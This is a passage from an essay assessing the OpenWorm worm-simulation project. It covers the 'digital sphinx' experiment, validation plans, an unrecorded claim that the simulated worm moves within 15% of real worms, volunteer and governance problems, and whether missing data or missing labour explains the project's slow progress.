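A more recent experiment shows that realistic movement is weak evidence about the model producing it. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fruit fly. They cite the 2014 OpenWorm article as one of their sources for the connectome, and set the strengths and effects of the connections by much the same rules as c302.

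The fly's body had 148 sensor readings for the angles of its legs and body and how those angles were changing. Brunton and colleagues mixed these readings at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that normally detects a smell might receive information about a leg joint. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. Brunton and colleagues trained this network, but not the worm's connections, by deep reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find outputs that earn a higher reward. The network earned its reward by copying the joint movements of real walking flies.

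The fly walked, with realistic joint angles and coordination between its legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues concluded that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity" and that their model reveals nothing about either animal. In their view, the trained network did all the learning, and the connectome only had to supply varied enough activity. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

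*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with reviews but without revisions. Its editors called the paper "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but wanted more analysis and a fuller description of the methods. One reviewer pointed out that Brunton and colleagues hadn't tested their claim about random networks, and suggested replacing the connectome with a random network or shuffling its connections. Without those controls, it remains possible that the worm's wiring contributed something useful. Two other reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the training may have drawn on a real ability of the worm's circuits to produce rhythms. One of them thought that a task such as navigating by sight might be harder with a worm's connectome.

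That reviewer also asked how anyone could have recognised a meaningless model from its results alone. Brunton and colleagues knew theirs was meaningless because they had deliberately combined parts that don't belong together. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly, the same realistic walking might have looked like evidence that the model was right.

The experiment supports Szigeti and colleagues' statement that matching behaviour is not sufficient, but it weakens their argument that a model with the right behaviour has captured the important functions. They could fairly reply that the sphinx reproduced only walking, while their argument concerned behaviour as a whole, but the recordings they planned to use also covered only a small part of what a worm does. OpenWorm's model has no trained network between its nerves and muscles, which makes this problem less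 likely. Still, one reviewer pointed out that the warning applies to any model with many adjustable numbers tuned to fit behaviour.

OpenWorm now takes a similar view. In its 2026 validation plan, *DD010*, it rejects testing behaviour alone because a model can move correctly for the wrong reasons. It proposes separate tests of single cells, the network, movement and the effects of interventions such as removing a neuron. The model should predict the direction of an intervention's effect in at least 70% of cases.

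### The claim of movement within 15%

In its February 2026 roadmap, OpenWorm says it has reached the milestone of bringing its simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency within 15% of those of normal worms in the 2013 database. It also says there that the software for checking movement is broken and that the standard simulation lasts 15 milliseconds.

The run covers at most about 1% of one body wave, which seems too short to support a claim about wave frequency. In *DD010*, OpenWorm says the movement test needs about five seconds of simulation, more than 300 times as long.

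The software also isn't ready. According to OpenWorm's *DD021* (2026), the movement toolbox was last changed on 16 January 2020 and doesn't work with Python 3.12. OpenWorm estimated that the eight repair tasks would take about 33 hours, but hadn't started any of them. It also still had to write code to convert Sibernetic's output into a format the toolbox can read. Its *Projects Overview* lists the toolbox as "Revival needed".

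OpenWorm's roadmap, validation plans and project pages contain no record of the comparison behind the 15% claim. They don't give measured values for the simulated worm or identify the run that produced the result. OpenWorm cites two 2018 articles for the wider milestone, and someone may have made the comparison with an earlier setup. But elsewhere OpenWorm gives 15% as a criterion for success, not as a result. Without a record, the claim is best treated as unverified.

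OpenWorm also needs to reconcile its target values. *DD021* gives the wavelength of a real worm's body wave as 0.5 to 0.8 millimetres, but *How We Know It's Working* gives about 1.5 millimetres. A model within 15% of one value could be off from the other by a factor of two.

Even with consistent targets, a 15% margin would be an easier test than the one planned in 2014. OpenWorm chose 15% because individual worms typically vary by 15 to 25% on these measures. But researchers can measure a group's average much more precisely. If worms vary by 20%, the average speed of 100 worms has a standard error of only 2%. A strain that was 15% slower would be easy to detect by comparing two groups of that size, because the difference would be about five times its standard error. A simulated worm could therefore meet the 15% target and still fail the statistical comparison that biologists use to identify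 mutants.

### Comparing signals between neurons

OpenWorm also plans to test whether activity spreads through its simulated nervous system as it does in a real one. The data would come from Randi, Sharma and colleagues' *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 immobilised worms and recorded calcium in the other neurons of the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310. This kind of data was not available in 2014, and it is a much more direct check on a model's internal workings than crawling speed.

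Randi and colleagues also compared their measurements with a model based on the connectome. The model used synapse counts as connection strengths and gene activity to estimate which connections were excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs of neurons that it predicted would respond strongly did tend to have larger responses, but the overall agreement was poor, even after they fitted the strengths and signs of the wired connections to the data. Part of the reason was signalling outside the synapses. For example, activating the neuron RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. These responses were weak or absent in *unc-31* mutants, which have a defect in releasing neuropeptides and some other chemical signals.

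These results are a warning for OpenWorm, whose current network also relies on the wiring diagram and doesn't yet include neuropeptides. They also suggest that a better model would need measured responses like those of Randi and colleagues, which predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than either the wiring diagram or the model based on it.

Under OpenWorm's proposed test, the model would run for 60 seconds without a stimulus. Software would calculate how closely each pair of neurons' activity rises and falls together, then compare the resulting table with the data from Randi and colleagues. To pass, the model would need a correlation above 0.5 with those data. A second test would switch off the model's neuropeptides and compare the change with the difference between normal and *unc-31* worms, requiring a correlation above 0.3.

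The first test, as written, compares different kinds of data. OpenWorm describes the data as correlations between all 302 neurons during spontaneous activity, but the atlas contains responses to stimulation and covers only neurons in the head. A correlation is also the same in both directions, whereas stimulating neuron A may affect neuron B even if stimulating B does not affect A. A fairer test would activate the simulated neurons one at a time and compare their responses with the measured ones. In the second test, switching off only neuropeptides in the model would not reproduce the *unc-31* mutant, because the mutation also disrupts the release of monoamines, the group of signals that includes dopamine and serotonin.

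The worms Randi and colleagues recorded are also a limited reference, because they were immobilised and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible left them much less active than normal worms. A model could reproduce their signals well and still get the activity of a freely crawling worm wrong, so OpenWorm would need the movement test as well.

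## Open collaboration and the reasons for slow progress

Szigeti and colleagues thought the worm was hard to model partly because of how scientists work. Laboratories store their data in incompatible formats, so outsiders can't easily combine it with their own. Many neuroscience studies are also statistically underpowered, meaning too small to reliably detect the effects they are looking for. Szigeti and colleagues blamed this on fragmented data, which they attributed partly to lax requirements for releasing data, methods and source code. As a result, modellers can use only part of what biologists have measured.

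Pooling data can make an effect much easier to detect. Suppose a mutation slows worms by half a standard deviation. A laboratory that compares 16 mutants with 16 normal worms has about a 30% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If four laboratories pool their results, with 64 worms in each group, the chance rises to about 80%. Common standards matter because pooling works only if the laboratories all measured speed in the same way.

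OpenWorm's remedy was open science, meaning research done in public by anyone who wants to help. Its members discussed intermediate results on the web, published a roadmap, used open mailing lists and public chats, and released all their code. Szigeti and colleagues expected this openness to attract more participants and leave a "paper trail" that would make results easier to reproduce. They described the project as "not centralized", with work done by individuals around the world whose own research overlapped with its goals.

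Data about the worm was indeed held in silos. To let programmers look up basic facts about its neurons in one place, OpenWorm's volunteers took the cells' names from one database and their neurotransmitters from another. They got one version of the connectome through a personal communication from another researcher, according to Sarma and colleagues. Open collaboration makes it easier to combine existing data, but someone still has to make the missing measurements.

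### Many sign-ups, few regulars

Early in 2014, before the article appeared, Gewaltig and Cannon (2014) reviewed about 50 software projects in *Current Practice in Software Development for Computational Neuroscience* and found that only about half still seemed to be maintained. They praised OpenWorm's large, active community and the high standard of its software. Most of the project's developers had no specific scientific training, but they could read the literature and implement the models, and researchers were starting to contribute data. Gewaltig and Cannon thought it "rather early to assess scientific outcomes". Cannon wasn't completely detached, since he had worked with Gleeson on the language that underlies NeuroML.

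They also warned about building software because it might be useful, before anyone needs it. One example was NeoSim, which, like Geppetto, was a framework for connecting simulators. It had five programmers at its peak but never attracted a user. OpenWorm ran a similar risk because it was building a platform for worm researchers in general rather than a tool for one laboratory's problem, though Szigeti and colleagues could cite experimenters who had asked for such tools.

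By 2018 more than 90 people from 16 countries had made substantive contributions. Sarma and colleagues counted 63 code repositories, 1,600 mailing-list subscribers and 171 members on the chat platform Slack, of whom 43 were active each week. The project still had no central source of funding.

Few of the people who were interested in OpenWorm became regular contributors. *DD011* (2026), the project's proposal for reorganising its volunteers, reports 940 sign-ups since 2013. It estimates that if 5% of them came back, the project would have 47 active contributors, more than it has ever had at once. OpenWorm's training badges suggest where people stop. Since 2016, 79 people have earned the badge for installing and running the simulation, 17 the badge for a tutorial on the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and nine the badge for exploring the muscle model.

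OpenWorm blames much of this loss on a gap in expertise. Its *AI-Native Contributor Model* (2026) reports that, of 940 applicants, more than 500 knew Python but 340 had no biology experience. Many capable programmers left because they would have needed long mentoring to learn the neuroscience. Gewaltig and Cannon had seen untrained developers as a strength of the project. Some clearly were, but most newcomers needed more help than the volunteers could give.

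The project has also become more formal since 2014. Its members incorporated a non-profit foundation in 2016, and OpenWorm's *Board of Directors* page now lists a board and a scientific advisory panel that includes John White, who published the connectome. The operations team has two members, Larson and Gleeson. *DD011* divides the project into seven areas but names no lead for any of them. The founder is responsible by default for any area without a lead, an arrangement OpenWorm calls "unsustainable".

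The vacancies are a little less serious than they look. They are in a system of ranks that OpenWorm has proposed but not adopted, and in the same document it suggests existing contributors for three of the senior roles. On its public roadmap, OpenWorm says that leads would speed up the work but that it can continue without them.

### Gaps in the paper trail

Anyone can still read OpenWorm's code and roadmap, but the reasons for its decisions are harder to find. According to OpenWorm's *Decision Process (How Design Decisions Are Made)*, members have settled design questions in informal chats, online debates and private conversations, or have left them to the founder. Often nobody wrote down the reasons, so newcomers proposed ideas that others had already rejected. OpenWorm also describes the founder as a "bottleneck for all decisions". It now wants a written document for every major decision,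 including the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

Public code doesn't guarantee that someone can repeat a result, either. OpenWorm's standard build takes each component from a named branch, which developers can change at any time, rather than from an exact version. Two people who build the simulation a year apart may therefore run different programs. OpenWorm plans to fix this by listing exact versions in a file. Nobody can now trace the claim that the simulated worm moves within 15% of real ones to a particular run, but such a file, saved with the results, would have helped.

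Still, outsiders know about most of these faults because OpenWorm has published them. A private laboratory might have the same problems without anyone outside finding out.

### What others have done with the tools

The case for common standards has held up better. OpenWorm has converted other laboratories' work into open formats, including models of two worm neurons that Nicoletti and colleagues published in 2019 and electrical recordings of a sensory neuron from Miriam Goodman's laboratory. A student converted the recordings in 2021 through Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software. OpenWorm's Connectome Toolbox now gives access to more than 30 datasets on the worm's wiring and signalling, and c302 can build a network from any connectome in it. This sharing of data and models is close to what Szigeti and colleagues meant by breaking down silos.

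Other researchers have also used OpenWorm's models for their own purposes. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) ran a 302-neuron network from c302 on a single Loihi 2, an Intel research chip whose artificial neurons communicate in spikes. They wrote software to translate NeuroML files for the chip and stimulated two touch neurons in the worm's tail for 300 milliseconds of simulated time. The chip finished in 0.026 seconds, while the NEURON simulator took 31 seconds on a small low-power computer, about 1,200 times as long.

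The experiment tested the chip and reveals little about worms. Rosen and colleagues used simple integrate-and-fire neurons, left out the muscles and set the strength of each connection from the number of anatomical contacts. Only the two stimulated neurons fired. On the chip, 18 of the 302 neurons showed any change in voltage, compared with 13 in NEURON. But Rosen and colleagues needed a small, complete nervous system in a standard format, and OpenWorm had one ready. This is real reuse, as are the tadpole built in Sibernetic and the websites built on Geppetto, but none of these projects answers a question about how a worm behaves.

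### "No progress" and the emulation debate

OpenWorm had critics in the debate over brain emulation. In 2011 Jeff Kaufman reviewed earlier worm simulations on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and future technology, and asked why nobody had yet "uploaded" a nematode. Larson replied that OpenWorm was working on a complete simulation. Ten years later another LessWrong post, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2021), claimed in its subtitle that there had been no progress. Its author had found no simulation that behaved like a real worm, and cited a 2015 CNN interview in which Larson said OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way to where it needed to be.

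Larson's estimate is hard to use as a measure of progress, because in the quotation he doesn't define the goal or explain how he arrived at the number. The estimate was still more cautious than some of the press coverage. KSL's *Scientists upload a worm's mind into a Lego robot* described a robot that approached obstacles and backed away from them, with a sonar sensor in place of the worm's nose neurons. In the same report, Larson said "we have a lot more to achieve".

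The most confident forecasts came from David Dalrymple, who ran a separate project at MIT called Nemaload. In 2011 he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. Dalrymple thought OpenWorm was relying on the wrong data. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but none of the components. Nemaload was meant to stimulate neurons in living worms with light thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded. Dalrymple left the project in 2012. His forecasts were badly wrong, but they were based on how quickly he expected this kind of measurement to work, and OpenWorm never adopted them.

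Kaufman later described a test for whether a worm had been uploaded. Experimenters would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, scan them and check whether each simulated worm responded as its group had learned to. The simulations he reviewed couldn't pass because their connection strengths were fixed and didn't come from any individual worm. Szigeti and colleagues had promised much less, proposing a framework for a family of models and mentioning learning only as something a model might eventually be tested on.

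This is a good reply to the complaint that OpenWorm failed to upload a worm. The claim of "no progress" is also too strong, since by 2018 the volunteers had connected a nervous system model to a body, though only in one direction. But a framework for worm researchers should help them learn about worms, and in 2018 Sarma and colleagues still considered the joined model too crude for that. The 2021 post's author later acknowledged that the original research had been incomplete, and added a comment from Dalrymple that the field had been understudied and underfunded.

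### Too few people or too few measurements?

Dalrymple's comment suggests an organisational explanation, and OpenWorm's own records support it. Sarma and colleagues describe timelines as "often fluid" and say that a task may wait months for someone with the right skills and motivation. Money has been scarce since the Kickstarter campaign. OpenWorm now takes donations through OpenCollective and uses some of them for small student stipends. One stipend, paid to Austin Klein, was evidently enough to get some overdue work done. Klein updated c302 and Sibernetic in the packaged simulation and set up automated tests of the build.

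Further evidence comes from the first phase of the 2026 roadmap, which consists of five jobs, including fixing the software versions and repairing the movement toolbox. OpenWorm's estimates for them add up to about 133 hours, or less than four weeks of full-time work. Even if the estimates are several times too low, missing biological data can't explain why the jobs were still unfinished when OpenWorm drew up the roadmap, because none of them requires a new experiment on a worm.

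Missing data can explain why the model's neurons are unrealistic. Researchers usually measure an ion channel's behaviour by patch clamping, in which they seal a fine glass tube against a cell and record the current through its membrane. Sarma and colleagues found such recordings for only "a small minority" of the worm's ion channels. Volunteers copied values from published graphs and fitted equations to them. For channels without recordings, they planned to borrow from related channels in other animals, though those channels may behave differently.

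Measurements are still scarce. OpenWorm plans to infer the channels of 128 distinct classes of neuron from gene activity, but it has conductance measurements for only about 20 neurons to show how the two are related. If each class needed values for 14 types of channel, the model would have 1,792 conductances, most of them inferred. OpenWorm calls this method uncertain and has a fallback in case it fails.

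A 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk* attributes OpenWorm's lack of substantial progress to missing data. Its author argues that the tools weren't ready in 2013. Patch clamping could record from only about three neurons at once, and the fast microscopes and bright calcium sensors that can follow the whole brain were only just becoming available. The author now proposes recording thousands of worms and using machine learning to work out the properties of each neuron and connection. The essay's optimism about this proposal deserves some caution because it is the author's own research programme, but the history of the tools doesn't depend on it.

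Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also describe brain models as "severely data-constrained". They add that observing a brain is often not enough, because many combinations of parameters can produce the same activity, so researchers need to stimulate or silence chosen neurons and record the effects. They also call for new kinds of research organisation with reliable long-term funding, partly because collecting such data is a large engineering job. Some of the measurements are missing because the work lacked funding. Dalrymple said that he wouldn't have had to cancel Nemaload if he had started with $1 million.

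The two explanations seem to apply to different failures. Lack of labour better explains OpenWorm's broken tools and one-way simulation, especially since BAAIWorm's builders closed the loop using data that was already available. But they too had to adjust unmeasured values until the model matched recordings. A bigger team would probably have given OpenWorm a working closed loop years ago, but the correct values would still have been unknown.

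Changing one factor at a time would give better evidence. A funder could pay a full-time team to build the best possible model from existing data, then test it on experiments the team hasn't seen, such as silencing particular neurons. If the model predicted the results well, organisation was the main obstacle. If several versions fitted the existing data equally well but predicted different results for the new experiments, the team would need more measurements. The reverse test would be to give OpenWorm's volunteers full recordings for a few more classes of neuron and see whether the model improved without extra staff.

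OpenWorm may soon carry out a rough version of the first test. It plans to let AI agents write code and hopes to register 50 to 100 of them within six months of launch. Each agent would have a human sponsor, and a person would approve every change. The agents could work through the software backlog and supply some of the expertise that volunteers lacked. If the backlog disappears and the simulated neurons still respond differently from real ones, a shortage of programmers will be a much less convincing explanation for the slow progress.
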